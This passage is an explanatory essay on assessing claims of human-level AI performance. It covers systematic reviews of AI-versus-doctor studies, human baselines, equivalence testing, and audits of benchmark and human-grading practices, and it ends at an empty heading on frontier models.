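# What reviews of AI-versus-clinician studies teach about claims of human-level AI

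## What a claim of human-level performance asserts

A claim of human-level performance states that an AI system does some piece of work at least as well as the people who normally do it. Researchers, companies and journalists make such claims about medical diagnosis, legal analysis, programming, translation, forecasting and a growing range of office work. Medicine has an unusually full record of checks on these claims. Since 2019, several teams have published systematic reviews of studies that compare AI with doctors. In a systematic review, researchers gather every study that meets fixed criteria and assess how well each was designed. Most of the faults these teams found could arise in any comparison of AI with experts.

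### One headline, five questions

Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) is a typical specimen. The news site reported on 1 May that an OpenAI model had reached a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67% of emergency room cases, against 55% for physicians. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician*, describe the experiment behind the headline in enough detail to answer five questions:

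1. Which humans did the AI beat?
2. At which task?
3. On which cases?
4. Who scored the answers, and how?
5. How uncertain is the result?

The doctors in the emergency room comparison were two attending physicians (fully trained hospital doctors) in internal medicine. Semafor's 55% is the score of the better one; the other reached 50%. The paper's abstract mentions a baseline of hundreds of physicians, but they worked on written cases in the paper's other experiments.

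Their task was narrower than the headline suggests. The model and the two doctors read text from each patient's record as it stood at three moments (arrival, first evaluation by a physician, and admission to a ward or intensive care) and listed up to five possible diagnoses. They did not examine patients or choose treatments. Brodeur and colleagues point out that emergency decisions often depend less on diagnostic accuracy than on who needs care first and what to do immediately. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, a set of comments for journalists, Gustavo Carneiro of the University of Surrey objected to the press release's phrase about "emergency room decisions", because the participants had offered second opinions and had not made any decisions.

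The team drew 76 patients at random from one teaching hospital in Boston. Random selection is a strength because it stops anyone from picking cases that suit the AI. By contrast, Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) covers a tool that was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on over 300 highly unusual and confusing cases. General physicians would refer many such patients to specialists, so a low score reflects the choice of cases as well as the doctors' skill.

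Two other attending physicians scored the lists in Boston. They rated each list from 0 to 5 without knowing whether a person or a model had written it, and a 4 or 5 (the list contains the true diagnosis or something very close) counted as success. The blinding worked, since the raters mostly said they couldn't tell when the team asked them to guess the source. However, they gave the same score only 54% of the time. Some of that disagreement doesn't matter, because a 4 and a 5 both count as success, but the scoring is still somewhat imprecise.

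A score of 67% on 76 patients has a 95% confidence interval of roughly ten points either way. If researchers repeated the study many times, 95% of the intervals computed this way would contain the true value. The model's lead was statistically significant at the first two stages but not at the third. Using only two doctors adds uncertainty that more patients would not remove. Their scores differed by five to nine points depending on the stage, and another pair might have narrowed or widened the gap to the model.

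Together, the answers make the headline's claim more specific: two raters scored o1's lists of diagnoses, written from the records of 76 patients at one hospital, above those of two internists, with a clear difference at two of the three stages. The result is still impressive, and o1 dates from December 2024; OpenAI has replaced it several times since. But the wording of a claim can change a lot even when the data don't. The team's 2024 preprint was titled *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician*. The journal version omits "superhuman", although its results are almost the same.

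### The basic terms

Seven terms recur in almost every study of this kind.

- The *human baseline* is the measured performance of the people with whom researchers compare an AI system. In the Boston experiment it was the scores of the two internists.
- The *reference standard* is the answer that scorers treat as correct. For a suspicious mole, it would usually be the biopsy result.
- The *test set* is the collection of cases or questions on which researchers measure performance, such as the 76 patient records.
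- A *retrospective study* runs on cases whose outcomes someone had already recorded, as when a team feeds a model ten-year-old chest X-rays from an archive.
- A *prospective study* fixes its method first and then collects new cases: a clinic settles its scoring rules in March and enrols every patient who arrives from April.
- *Sensitivity* is the share of people with a condition whom a test correctly flags, or true positives ÷ (true positives + false negatives). A system that flags 45 of 50 cancers has a sensitivity of 90%.
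- *Specificity* is the share of people without the condition whom the test correctly clears, or true negatives ÷ (true negatives + false positives). A system that clears 760 of 950 healthy people has a specificity of 80%.

Sensitivity and specificity need to be read together because most systems can trade one for the other. A system typically produces a score, and its developers choose the threshold above which it flags a patient. Lowering the threshold catches more cancers but also flags more healthy people. A program that flags everybody has a sensitivity of 100% and is useless. So a claim that an AI is "more sensitive than radiologists" means little without its specificity at the same threshold.

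Medical researchers have long had rules for reporting such numbers. *PRISMA-DTA for Abstracts*, a guideline for summarising reviews of medical tests, describes a test accuracy study as one that compares a test's results with a reference standard. *STARD 2015* is the matching 30-item checklist for single studies. Its items include the intended use of the test, the choice of reference standard, whether the people reading the test worked blind, and confidence intervals, which together cover most of the five questions. According to *Developing a reporting guideline for artificial intelligence-centred diagnostic test accuracy studies*, these studies usually apply the test and the reference standard to the same patients.

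A claim of human-level performance requires two accuracy measurements, one of the machine and one of the people, preferably on the same cases, and a comparison between them. Standards have been weakest for the human measurement. Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022), in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, found that machine learning researchers had no agreed framework for measuring people, and proposed one. In medicine, the *Systematic review of the performance evaluation of clinicians* sorts studies of doctors working with and without AI by their experimental setup, participants, design, samples and statistics. These categories overlap heavily with the five questions.

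Outside medicine, a reference standard may not exist. A forecast can be checked against what happens, but no test comparable to a biopsy can establish whether a legal brief is good, so other lawyers' opinions have to serve as the standard.

### Which human?

"Better than humans" can refer to at least four quite different opponents.

The average practitioner is usually the lowest standard of comparison, and how low it is depends on whom the researchers include. Nagendran, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial intelligence versus clinicians*, a review of AI systems that read medical images, warn that non-experts in the comparison group can lower the human average and make the algorithm look better than it is. Some researchers want a broad sample. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, given the same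 instructions and tools as the AI. That is a reasonable baseline for general cognitive ability, but it would not help a firm judge whether a system can do the work of a tax lawyer.

Even an "average" needs a definition. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a set of interactive puzzles, tests ten members of the public on each puzzle environment. It ranks those who complete a level by the number of actions they used and takes the upper-median performer as the baseline. The ranking excludes people who never complete the level, so the baseline is somewhat better than the typical participant's performance. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) argues for placing each AI score on the whole distribution of human performance instead of comparing it with a single point such as "average person" or "expert". This seems right where the data exist, but few studies test enough people to estimate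 the distribution.

The best individual is sometimes a far higher bar, but "best human" in a published comparison means only the best of those who took part. *MANBench* (2025), a test of reasoning over images and text, reports that its best participant was a 21-year-old student with a background in algorithm competitions, and states that the student does not represent the highest level of expertise in the world. The bar also depends on the size of the group. If participants are random draws from a profession, the best of *n* stands on average at the *n*/(*n* + 1) point of the distribution, which is the 67th percentile for the best of two and the 91st for the best of ten.

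*TasteVal* (2026), which measures judgement in designing AI experiments, uses a more demanding baseline. It recruited 24 people with research experience in the relevant areas and paid each to study the field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand. At least two people attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline for that task. Across many tasks, this produces a composite expert who may be stronger than any one of the 24.

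Where two radiologists read every mammogram, a system that beats one radiologist has not necessarily beaten the service it might replace. Suppose three doctors are each right 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently. A majority vote among them is right 78% of the time, so a system that scores 74% beats each doctor but loses to the three together. Real doctors tend to make mistakes on the same hard cases, which shrinks the gain from voting, but the gap between one person and a group is often large enough to reverse a study's main conclusion.

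A person with their usual tools is the opponent that matters most for practical decisions, I would say, if one had to pick.

Doctors look things up when they work. In the written-case experiments, Brodeur and colleagues compared the model with physicians who had "conventional resources", meaning internet search and reference services such as UpToDate, and separately with physicians who also had an AI model, GPT-4. People's usual tools change, and they increasingly include AI. *TasteVal* gave its experts the same AI coding assistant as the systems under test but barred them from using AI to design experiments or interpret results. This restriction isolates human judgement, but it also means that a system that beats these experts has not been shown to beat a researcher who is free to use AI throughout.

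### "No significant difference" and "just as good"

Many claims are that AI matches experts, not that it beats them. Matching is harder to demonstrate than it looks. Researchers often infer it from a failure to find a difference, but a study can miss a difference that exists.

A significance test measures how surprising a gap as large as the one observed would be if the machine and the humans were really equal. If the gap is not surprising enough, researchers report no significant difference. But a study with only a handful of cases will seldom find a significant difference, even if a real one exists. In an experiment by Brodeur and colleagues with six written cases, the model scored about 20 percentage points above physicians with conventional resources, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.4 to 40.9, and they wrote that it "performed comparably". The interval barely includes zero, and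 it also includes a lead of 40 points. Six cases are too few to distinguish equal performance from a large advantage for the model, and if anything these results favor a large advantage.

To show equivalence, researchers have to choose a margin, *d*, for the largest difference they are willing to ignore. They have to do this before they see the results, because afterward they could pick a margin that fits. They then need enough cases for the whole confidence interval of the difference to lie between −*d* and +*d*. If they only want to show that the AI is not meaningfully worse (non-inferiority), the lower end of the interval must stay above −*d*, but the upper end can take any value. The six cases fail an equivalence test with a margin of 5 points, or of 20, but they would pass a non-inferiority test with a margin of 5.

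Showing that two performances fall within a narrow margin takes many cases. When the AI and the clinicians are each right about 80% of the time and work on separate cases, a confidence interval for the difference of 5 percentage points either way takes nearly 500 cases per side. Fewer are needed if both work on the same cases. *A comparison of deep learning performance against health-care professionals* (2019), an otherwise careful review, calls the two "equivalent" in its abstract without stating a margin. The opposite mistake is also possible, since a very large study can find a statistically significant difference that is too small for any patient or client to notice.

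### Four known weaknesses, and why they matter

The clinical reviews documented four weaknesses. Human baselines were weak, because researchers tested few people and sometimes mixed experts with novices. Tasks were unrealistic, because doctors often had to judge an image without the history, examination or colleagues they would normally have. Test sets were selective, because the chosen cases did not reflect the usual mix in a clinic. The data were also mostly retrospective, so most systems were tested on archived cases rather than new patients.

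The systems in those early reviews read images. Today's language models do far more, which makes the choice of test tasks a bigger problem. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which examines claims about artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can do), argues that performance on a set of tasks is only as general as the set, and that the party making the claim chooses the set. The paper adds that a result is not false just because the developer picked the benchmark. It also grants that if a system does expert-level work across a wide range of paid jobs, demanding further proof of generality starts to seem metaphysical.

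The wording of these claims matters because people act on them. Hospitals and firms use them to decide whether to deploy a system, and Nagendran and colleagues worried that headlines about AI beating doctors were adding to pressure to deploy too early. Employers use them to decide how many people to hire or keep, and can mistake a comparison on one task for a comparison on a whole job. AI developers use them to decide on safeguards. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of models' chemical and biological capabilities, calls on developers to publish human baselines with their statistical uncertainty and to note any important differences between the humans' test and the model's.

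Scepticism about a claim of human-level performance is not always the cautious choice, because wrongly rejecting a claim can cause harm, as can wrongly accepting one. A hospital that believes an inflated claim may put patients at risk. A developer that sets its human baseline too high may conclude that a dangerous model still falls short of experts, and release it with too little protection.

Researchers have tested claims of human-level performance with six broad kinds of study. The first and most artificial kind uses exams and question sets that have a human score for comparison. The second gives AI and professionals the same past cases. In the third, graders compare finished professional work without knowing whether AI or a professional made it, often with a record of how long each piece took. The fourth uses live contests, sealed forecasts and open problems to test the system on questions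 whose answers nobody has yet. The fifth is randomised trials, which assign patients, students or workers by chance to a service with or without AI. The sixth is observational studies of systems already in everyday use.

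## What systematic reviews of AI-versus-clinician studies found

Between 2019 and 2021, three teams reviewed the studies behind headlines about AI that reads scans and photographs as well as doctors. The systems used deep learning, in which a program learns from many labelled images which features matter. Later reviews of language-model studies found several of the same faults.

### A near tie in fourteen studies

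*A comparison of deep learning performance against health-care professionals in detecting diseases* (Liu, Faes and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 82 studies that compared deep learning with health professionals on medical images. Among the 69 studies with enough data to calculate accuracy, sensitivity ranged from 9.7% to 100% and specificity from 38.9% to 100%.

Most of the 82 studies could not support a fair comparison. Only 25 used external validation, testing the system on data from a different place or period than the data it was developed on. A system trained and tested on images from one hospital may depend on quirks of that hospital's scanners, and its accuracy may drop elsewhere. Only 14 of those 25 tested the AI and the professionals on the same sample. In the other 11, one side could have had easier cases.

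Liu and colleagues pooled the results of the 14:

| | Deep learning (95% interval) | Health professionals (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 87.0% (83.0 to 90.2) | 86.4% (79.9 to 91.0) |
| Specificity | 92.5% (85.1 to 96.4) | 90.5% (80.6 to 95.7) |

The averages are almost level, which is why the team called the two equivalent, but the intervals are wide. The difference in sensitivity could lie anywhere from about 6 points in the professionals' favour to 7 in the AI's, and the difference in specificity from about 7 points in the professionals' favour to 11 in the AI's. These ranges are rough because they treat the AI and human estimates as independent, though both come from the same studies. The width matters in practice because a 7-point loss of specificity would mean 7,000 extra false alarms among 100,000 healthy people.

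The pooled comparison also uses only the most accurate result from each study. A study may report several versions of its algorithm or several groups of readers, and picking the best result afterwards helps whichever side had more results to choose from. Liu and colleagues described the shortage of externally validated, same-sample comparisons as a major finding. That finding is probably more useful for assessing claims about AI than the tie between AI and clinicians.

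### Eighty-one studies and their abstracts

Nagendran and colleagues covered much of the same literature but examined how researchers had designed their studies and what they claimed. They did not pool results because they expected the specialties and outcomes to differ too much. They included studies that compared a deep learning system with at least one expert, provided the people in the comparison had not helped to set the reference standard. By June 2019, 81 non-randomised studies met these criteria. Only two randomised trials had published results, and in one, on childhood cataracts, the AI was less accurate than senior doctors.

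Nine of the 81 studies were prospective, and six of those took place in a real clinical setting, with the algorithm built into patients' care. In 33 studies the doctors saw only the image. The median comparison group included four experts. Only 14 studies reported calculating how many cases they needed. Data were public for four studies, code for six, and both for one, so outsiders could rarely recheck the labels or show the same images to more doctors.

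Nagendran and colleagues rated 58 of the 81 studies at high risk of bias, meaning they judged that the design could distort the result. They used PROBAST, a set of questions for assessing models that predict a diagnosis or outcome. Most of the problems were in the analysis. Some studies had too few patients or left some out of the analysis. Others used unsuitable measures of performance or did not account for overfitting, where a model fits chance patterns in its training data and so looks better than it is. PROBAST's four domains (participants, predictors, outcomes and analysis) do not cover the human comparison group. A study could therefore be rated well even if it compared the model with a single doctor, so the small panels of clinicians are a weakness in addition to those reflected in the 58 poor ratings.

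The abstracts were much more favorable to AI. In 61 of the 81, researchers described AI as at least comparable to clinicians (superior in 23, comparable or better in 13, and comparable in 25). In two, they reported that it was not superior. Such results may be rare partly because researchers don't submit, or journals don't accept, papers in which the new system does worse than clinicians.

Only nine of the 81 abstracts mentioned the need for further prospective trials, and none of those nine was among the 23 that claimed superiority. If the caveats had been distributed at random, the chance of this would have been about one in 25. Abstracts that claimed superiority therefore seem to have been less likely to mention the need for more trials.

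Researchers use the word *spin* for wording that makes a result sound stronger than the study supports. Leaving a caveat out of an abstract is a mild case, and Nagendran and colleagues accept that abstracts have tight word limits. But in 50 of the 81 studies, the researchers didn't call for prospective work in the discussion section either, where they had more room. In seven studies, they wrote that the algorithm was ready for clinical use, though they had tested it prospectively in a real clinic in only two of the seven. One team with a purely retrospective study put a web address in its abstract where patients could upload their own eye scans.

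### What four experts can show

A median of four experts means at least half of the studies had four or fewer. Suppose four radiologists read the same test set and get 70%, 75%, 80% and 95% of the cases right, while an AI system gets 88%. The radiologists' mean is 80%, so a press release could announce that AI beats radiologists by eight percentage points.

But the four are standing in for a whole profession, and another four would have had a different mean. The calculation goes as follows:

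1. The standard deviation of the four scores, a measure of how far apart they are, is 10.8 points.
2. Dividing by the square root of the number of experts (2) gives a standard error of 5.4 points.
3. With only four scores, a 95% interval extends 3.18 standard errors either side of the mean. The multiplier is larger than the familiar 1.96 because four people give a poor estimate of the spread.
4. The interval is therefore 80 ± 17.2, or about 63 to 97.

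The AI's 88 is well inside. The average radiologist might score 70 on this test, or 92, and the study can't tell which.

If the radiologists differ this much in skill, adding radiologists would narrow the interval, but adding images would barely change it. With nine radiologists and the same spread of scores, the interval would run from about 72 to 88, and the AI would be right at its edge. With 16, it would run from about 74 to 86, and the AI would be clearly ahead of the average. At least three quarters of the studies that Nagendran and colleagues reviewed had nine experts or fewer.

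A single person can also change the result a lot. Without the radiologist who scored 95%, the mean falls to 75% and the AI's lead grows from 8 points to 13. Researchers therefore need to decide who counts as an expert before they see the scores.

Even when an AI outperforms every expert in a study, the result does not prove that it is better than experts in general. If the AI's ability were drawn from the same distribution as the experts', it would beat all four experts in a group one time in five by chance. It would have to beat 19 experts for that chance to fall to one in 20.

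Comparing an AI with four experts is enough to reveal a very large gap. An AI that scored 40% on this test would clearly be far below the profession. A clinic that employs exactly these four radiologists can also find out whether the system is more accurate than they are, provided it has enough cases. The problem is extending the result to radiologists in general.

### Breast screening and the direction of bias

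A weak study design could make an AI system look worse than it is, not just better, so it helps to compare strong and weak designs on the same task. Breast screening nearly allows this comparison. *Use of artificial intelligence for image analysis in breast cancer screening programmes* (Freeman, Geppert and colleagues, 2021) reviewed the evidence for the UK National Screening Committee, which wanted to know whether AI was ready to read mammograms. The review found 12 studies, none prospective.

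Eight of the 12 studies compared AI, alone or as an aid, with a single radiologist. Most of these used an enriched test set, which has a larger share of positive or hard cases than ordinary practice. In real screening, doctors find cancer in only 0.6% to 0.8% of women.

| Evidence | Women | Share with cancer | Human comparison | Systems more accurate than one radiologist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contest using Swedish screening records | 68,008 | 1.1% | Original decision in the clinic | 0 of 32 |
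| Swedish cohort | 8,805 | 8.4% | Original decision in the clinic | 1 of 3 |
| US cohort | 3,097 | 22.2% | Original decision in the clinic | 1 of 1 |
| Five laboratory studies | 1,086 in total | 40% to 74% | Radiologists reading for the experiment | 5 of 5 |

In the three larger studies, 34 of 36 systems were less accurate than one radiologist. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because 31 of the 36 were entries in a single contest and another combined the eight best entries. But even the best entry, with its threshold set to match the first radiologist's sensitivity, correctly cleared only 88% of women without cancer, compared with 96.7% for the radiologist. In Sweden, two radiologists read each mammogram and settle disagreements, and no system was as accurate as their joint decision.

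All five small studies favoured AI. One likely reason is the laboratory effect, Freeman and colleagues' term for radiologists reading differently in an experiment, where no patient depends on the answer. In one of the five, the radiologists correctly cleared only 67% of the women without cancer, about 30 percentage points below the Swedish radiologists in daily practice. National habits and the choice of cases explain part of that gap. Even so, beating radiologists who perform at that level in an experiment does not show that a system would beat them at work.

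The large and small studies tested different systems, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of study size. Quality varied a lot between products. In the Swedish cohort, which overlapped with the contest's population, one commercial system detected 81.9% of cancers and two others detected about 67%, compared with 77.4% for the first radiologist. The small studies may have tested better software than most of the contest entries.

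The larger studies were also probably somewhat unfair to AI. Doctors had generally ordered biopsies only when the original radiologists saw something suspicious. If the AI flagged a real cancer that the radiologists had missed, and the cancer did not come to light during follow-up, the study counted a correct answer as a false alarm. Freeman and colleagues judged that such effects were likely to make AI's specificity look too low and its sensitivity too high. But the effect is far too small to explain the contest result. To account for the 8.7-point gap in specificity, there would have to be roughly 5,900 women with missed cancers, nearly eight times the number in whom doctors found cancer.

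The bias in the small studies probably favoured AI. That conclusion is about study design and is less dated than the review's verdict on the software. The review's search ended in May 2021, and *Performance of artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening programmes* (2025) describes rapid growth in the evidence since then. The 34 results in which AI did worse than clinicians are therefore weak evidence about the systems hospitals can buy today.

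### Reviews of language models

Researchers mostly tested language models on material that was easy to obtain. *Testing and Evaluation of Health Care Applications of Large Language Models* (Bedi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 519 studies from 2022 to 2024 and found that only one in 20 used real patient data. Inside Precision Medicine reported an old comparison that likens the approach of the other studies to certifying a car as roadworthy by giving it a multiple-choice questionnaire.

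OpenEvidence's *Systematic Review of 519 Evaluations of LLMs Used in Healthcare* found that almost 45% of the studies tested medical knowledge, for example with licensing exam questions, and another 19.5% tested diagnosis. Few studies tested paperwork, where a hospital might want help first. *Large language models in healthcare quality management*, which restates the review's counts, gives 0.2% each for billing codes and prescriptions. To decide when to overrule a model, a doctor needs to know its calibration, which is whether its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Only 1.2% of the studies measured calibration, while 95.4% measured accuracy.

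*LLM-assisted systematic review of large language models in clinical medicine* (Chen, Alyakin and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest update. It used language models to help sort a literature too large to review by hand, and identified 4,609 studies published between January 2022 and September 2025. Of these, 1,857 used simulated scenarios, 1,704 used exam-style tasks, and 1,048 used data from real patients. Only 19 of the 4,609 were prospective randomised trials. At least a quarter of the studies had samples smaller than 30.

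The share with real patient data is 23% here, against 5% in the earlier review. Some of the increase could be progress, but the two reviews covered different periods and may have defined "real" data differently. A review of a single specialty, *Evaluating Large Language Models in Ophthalmology*, found a similar share of 24%, or 45 of 187 studies. In another 48, the researchers didn't describe their methods well enough to tell where the data came from. Only 63 of the 187 compared a model with ophthalmologists.

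How did the models do against doctors? Takita, Kabata and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analysis of diagnostic performance comparison between generative AI*, pooled 83 studies of diagnosis published up to June 2024. The models were right 52.1% of the time on average. Seventeen of the studies also tested physicians:

| Physicians compared with AI | Physicians' lead in accuracy | 95% interval |
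|---|---|---|
| All physicians | 9.9 points | −2.3 to 22.0 |
| Non-experts | 0.6 points | −14.5 to 15.7 |
| Experts | 15.8 points | 4.4 to 27.1 |

There is reasonably secure evidence that the AI models of the time had not reached the level of an expert. The claim that they matched non-experts is much shakier, because the interval for that comparison is 30 points wide and is compatible with a large lead for either side. The 17 studies were small, with a median of 60 cases by the review's own list, and only three tested experts and non-experts together. Most of the apparent gap between the two kinds of doctor therefore comes from comparing different studies, with different cases and different models.

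Even so, the result depends heavily on which humans the AI is compared with. The same pooled data would support both a company's claim that its model showed "no significant difference from physicians" and a critic's claim that experts beat it by 16 points.

Chen and colleagues found the same dependence across a larger set of 1,046 head-to-head comparisons. Language models outperformed humans in 33% of them, and the result depended strongly on how realistic the task was and how well trained the humans were. Humans did not necessarily win the other 67%, which can include ties. The percentage also gives every comparison equal weight, so a test on 20 exam questions counts as much as one on 2,000 patients.

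All these studies compare AI with doctors, but many hospitals want to know whether doctors do better with AI than without it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, reviewed studies of this question and called the evidence "preliminary yet highly uncertain". They recommend multi-centre trials in routine clinical work, with methods registered in advance.

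### What a poor rating does and does not mean

A high risk of bias is a reason to doubt a study's result, but the result may still be correct. Takita and colleagues rated 63 of their 83 studies at high risk and found no significant difference between the results of those studies and the other 20. The comparison between AI and physicians also barely changed when they kept only the low-risk studies. With so few low-risk studies, however, they could have missed a moderate difference.

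The reasons for the ratings help to explain this. Many studies scored badly because they had few cases, which makes a result imprecise but doesn't bias it in a particular direction. Others scored badly because nobody outside the company knows what a commercial model was trained on. The model's score is too high if the test cases were in its training data (contamination), but a study without contamination gets the same poor rating even though it may be sound. In breast screening, by contrast, reviewers could explain why the results might mislead, because radiologists read differently in a laboratory, and could cite larger studies that found the opposite. Criticisms of that kind give much better grounds for expecting a claim to fail.

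Pooled averages are also a problem because AI systems change faster than reviewers can work. Suppose ten studies test an old model that is right 45% of the time, and five test a newer one that is right 75% of the time. The average across the 15 is 55%, which describes neither model. Similarly, the 52.1% average in the review by Takita and colleagues depends heavily on older models. GPT-4 appeared in 54 of the 83 studies and GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, in 40, while GPT-4o appeared in two.

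The literature search for that review ended six months before the release of o1, the model in the Boston emergency room experiment. Even Chen and colleagues, who searched up to September 2025, missed every model released in 2026. These averages describe older systems and are a poor guide to the limits of current ones.

The findings about method don't go out of date in the same way. A comparison with four experts is as uninformative for a 2026 model as for a 2019 one, and testing a newer model on exam questions is still not testing it on patients. Whether the same faults are common outside medicine is a separate question. Nagendran and colleagues suspected that many other kinds of AI paper had similar problems, but they had assessed only medical imaging and would not draw that conclusion from their own data.

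## What reviews of AI evaluations outside medicine found

Audits of AI research in other fields suggest that Nagendran and colleagues were right to suspect similar problems there. Most new benchmarks (standard test sets for comparing AI systems) come without a measure of statistical uncertainty, and few use complete real-world tasks. About two thirds have no human comparison. When people do take part, researchers often say little about who they were.

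### Human scores in language benchmarks

Before ChatGPT, claims that language models outperformed people rested mainly on benchmarks. In *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023) examined how researchers had obtained the human scores for two well-known benchmarks, SuperGLUE (ten language-understanding tasks) and SQuAD (questions about Wikipedia passages). Humans ranked eighth on SuperGLUE's leaderboard, and the best systems beat them on six of the ten tasks.

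Most of the humans were crowdworkers, who do small online tasks for pay. On one SuperGLUE reading task, they earned an average of $3.60 an hour. Workers on the first version of SQuAD earned $9 an hour and were advised to spend about 24 seconds on each question. Crowdworkers are a reasonable choice because these tasks need no professional training, but their scores may reflect hurried work.

On seven of the SuperGLUE tasks, people answered only 3% to 40% of the questions that the systems answered. The share was smallest on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, where people answered 100 of 3,245. They got 89.0% right, and the best of the leading systems got 92.4%. But a score of 89% on 100 questions has a 95% confidence interval of about six points either way, so the system's lead could be due to which questions people were given.

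Researchers also combined people's answers in different ways. For most tasks, they took a majority vote of four or five people, which tends to raise the human score. For the first version of SQuAD, they treated one worker's answer as the human attempt and the other workers' answers as correct. If two workers highlighted slightly different phrases, the difference could count as a human error.

Some of the answer keys were wrong. In one passage, an art collector dies at 81, but the key marks "At the age of 81" and "80 years old" as correct and "81" as incorrect. A careful reader loses points on such questions, while a system trained on similar ones can learn the key's errors. People scored 81.8 on the task that includes this passage, and the best of the leading systems scored 89.6.

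Declerck and colleagues gave examples of errors but did not count them, and they searched mainly in tasks where the human scores looked suspiciously low. They also showed 25 people at a Danish conference six pairs of sentences and asked whether a word had the same meaning in both sentences of each pair. Most people disagreed with the answer key on three of the six pairs. The team had already listed some of those pairs as doubtful, so this result is not an estimate of the overall error rate.

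The team also describes an earlier study by Nangia and Bowman, which checked SuperGLUE's predecessor more systematically. When they kept only the questions on which all five people agreed, the gap between humans and systems widened by more than three points on average. Part of that increase is automatic, because the filter removes questions that people find hard. But on some tasks the systems also did worse on the unanimous questions than on the full set, which suggests they had learned patterns in the doubtful ones.

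Declerck and colleagues concluded that the evidence did not establish superhuman performance or show that humans were still better. Researchers had trained the systems specifically for these tasks, and general-purpose models have since far surpassed those systems.

Cowley and colleagues had already complained that the studies behind SuperGLUE's human scores left out basic facts, such as how many people took part or how much their scores varied. They also pointed to a claim of better-than-human image recognition that relied on a comparison with a single person. Their framework has three principles: allowing for differences between human and machine cognition, giving both matching trials, and following the normal practices of experimental psychology, such as pilot studies and attention checks.

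They tried it on a task about learning from few examples. The 134 participants saw five pictures of each of five kinds of object and one picture of a sixth kind, and then sorted new pictures. The objects were computer-generated nonsense shapes, because people would have recognised real ones from experience. Blurred reminders stayed on the screen so that the task would not become a memory test.

| Trials | People correct | Algorithm correct |
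|---|---|---|
| Easy, five examples | 94.6% | 92.7% |
| Easy, one example | 95.8% | 54.4% |
| Hard, five examples | 71.9% | 79.6% |
| Hard, one example | 70.4% | 36.7% |

The third row alone would support a headline about AI beating humans by eight points, but in the fourth row people are 34 points ahead. The algorithm was simple and its scores are out of date, but the table shows that a single average could have hidden large differences between the rows.

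They suggest leaving out trials that people may find too difficult or frustrating, because participants who give up produce poor data. This advice is debatable, because those may also be the trials on which a machine has its largest advantage.

### Missing statistics and artificial tasks

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) carried out the largest of these audits, *Measuring what Matters*. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading AI conferences between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search and a language model narrowed these to 522, and 29 experts then selected and coded 445 that introduced a benchmark for language models. The main concern was construct validity, which is how well a test measures the ability it is said to measure.

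Only 16.0% of the benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. For the rest, readers can't easily tell whether a two-point lead is due to chance. Similarly, few of the medical imaging studies reported a sample-size calculation.

Human baselines appeared in 32.4% of the evaluations reviewed. Anyone who claims human-level performance on one of the others has to take a human score from elsewhere, probably from people who worked under different conditions.

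Fewer than 10% of the papers used complete real-world tasks, such as writing a working database query from a plain-language request. 40.7% used at least some tasks that researchers had constructed for the purpose, such as fictional conversations with questions about what each speaker believes. Just over half (53.4%) offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to.

Case selection was a problem too. In about 39% of the benchmarks, researchers chose at least some questions because they were easy to get. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam that students take without calculators. The exam uses numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so a high score is weak evidence of how well a model handles problems with awkward numbers. In medicine the usual complaint was that test sets had too many hard or positive cases, but the effect is similar, because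 the score applies to a mix of questions that users won't meet.

These percentages are approximate, because two experts coding the same paper agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The review covers papers only through 2024, so it describes the field's practices before the current generation of models.

*BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024), a smaller audit, scored 24 prominent benchmarks on 46 criteria, from design to maintenance. For 14 of them, the developers had neither tested the same model more than once nor reported statistical significance or uncertainty. For 17, they had provided no easy way to reproduce the original results.

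A benchmark's popularity did not reliably indicate its quality. MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test that AI companies reported for years, scored lowest, with 5.5 out of 15. GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, scored 11.0. Companies listed results on both without mentioning the difference in quality.

### People as graders

Long AI-written texts such as summaries, dialogue and stories have no answer key, so people have to judge them. In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) examined how researchers organise this grading. They read 284 papers from computational linguistics conferences in 2024 and 2025 and checked each for 20 details that another team would need to repeat the grading. The median number reported was seven, though they had expected most studies to report 15 or 16.

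Only 9% reported statistical measures such as confidence intervals or significance tests. None used a power analysis, which calculates how large a sample must be to detect a difference of a given size. About half included the instructions for graders, and 65% gave no information about the platform used to recruit them. Where researchers stated the number of graders, the median was three.

Using three graders raises a different problem from using four experts in a typical medical imaging study. The AI was compared with those experts, whereas graders mark the AI's work and sometimes a human's as well. If the same strict grader marks both, the strictness largely cancels out. But if graders prefer long, confident prose and one side writes that way more often, their preference favors that side, and with only three graders it can decide the result.

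Some graders also had a stake in the outcome. Among the papers that described their graders, 13% used their own authors. Cowley and colleagues advise against including members of the research team in a human comparison, because team members have fixed ideas about how to do the task. The risk of bias seems at least as great when authors grade, since they may recognise their own system's output.

Mei and colleagues gave credit for any mention of a detail, however thin, so they probably overestimate how much a reader can learn from these papers. They may also underestimate how well the studies were done, because a team that trained its graders carefully but didn't report it got no credit.

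### Reports on frontier models

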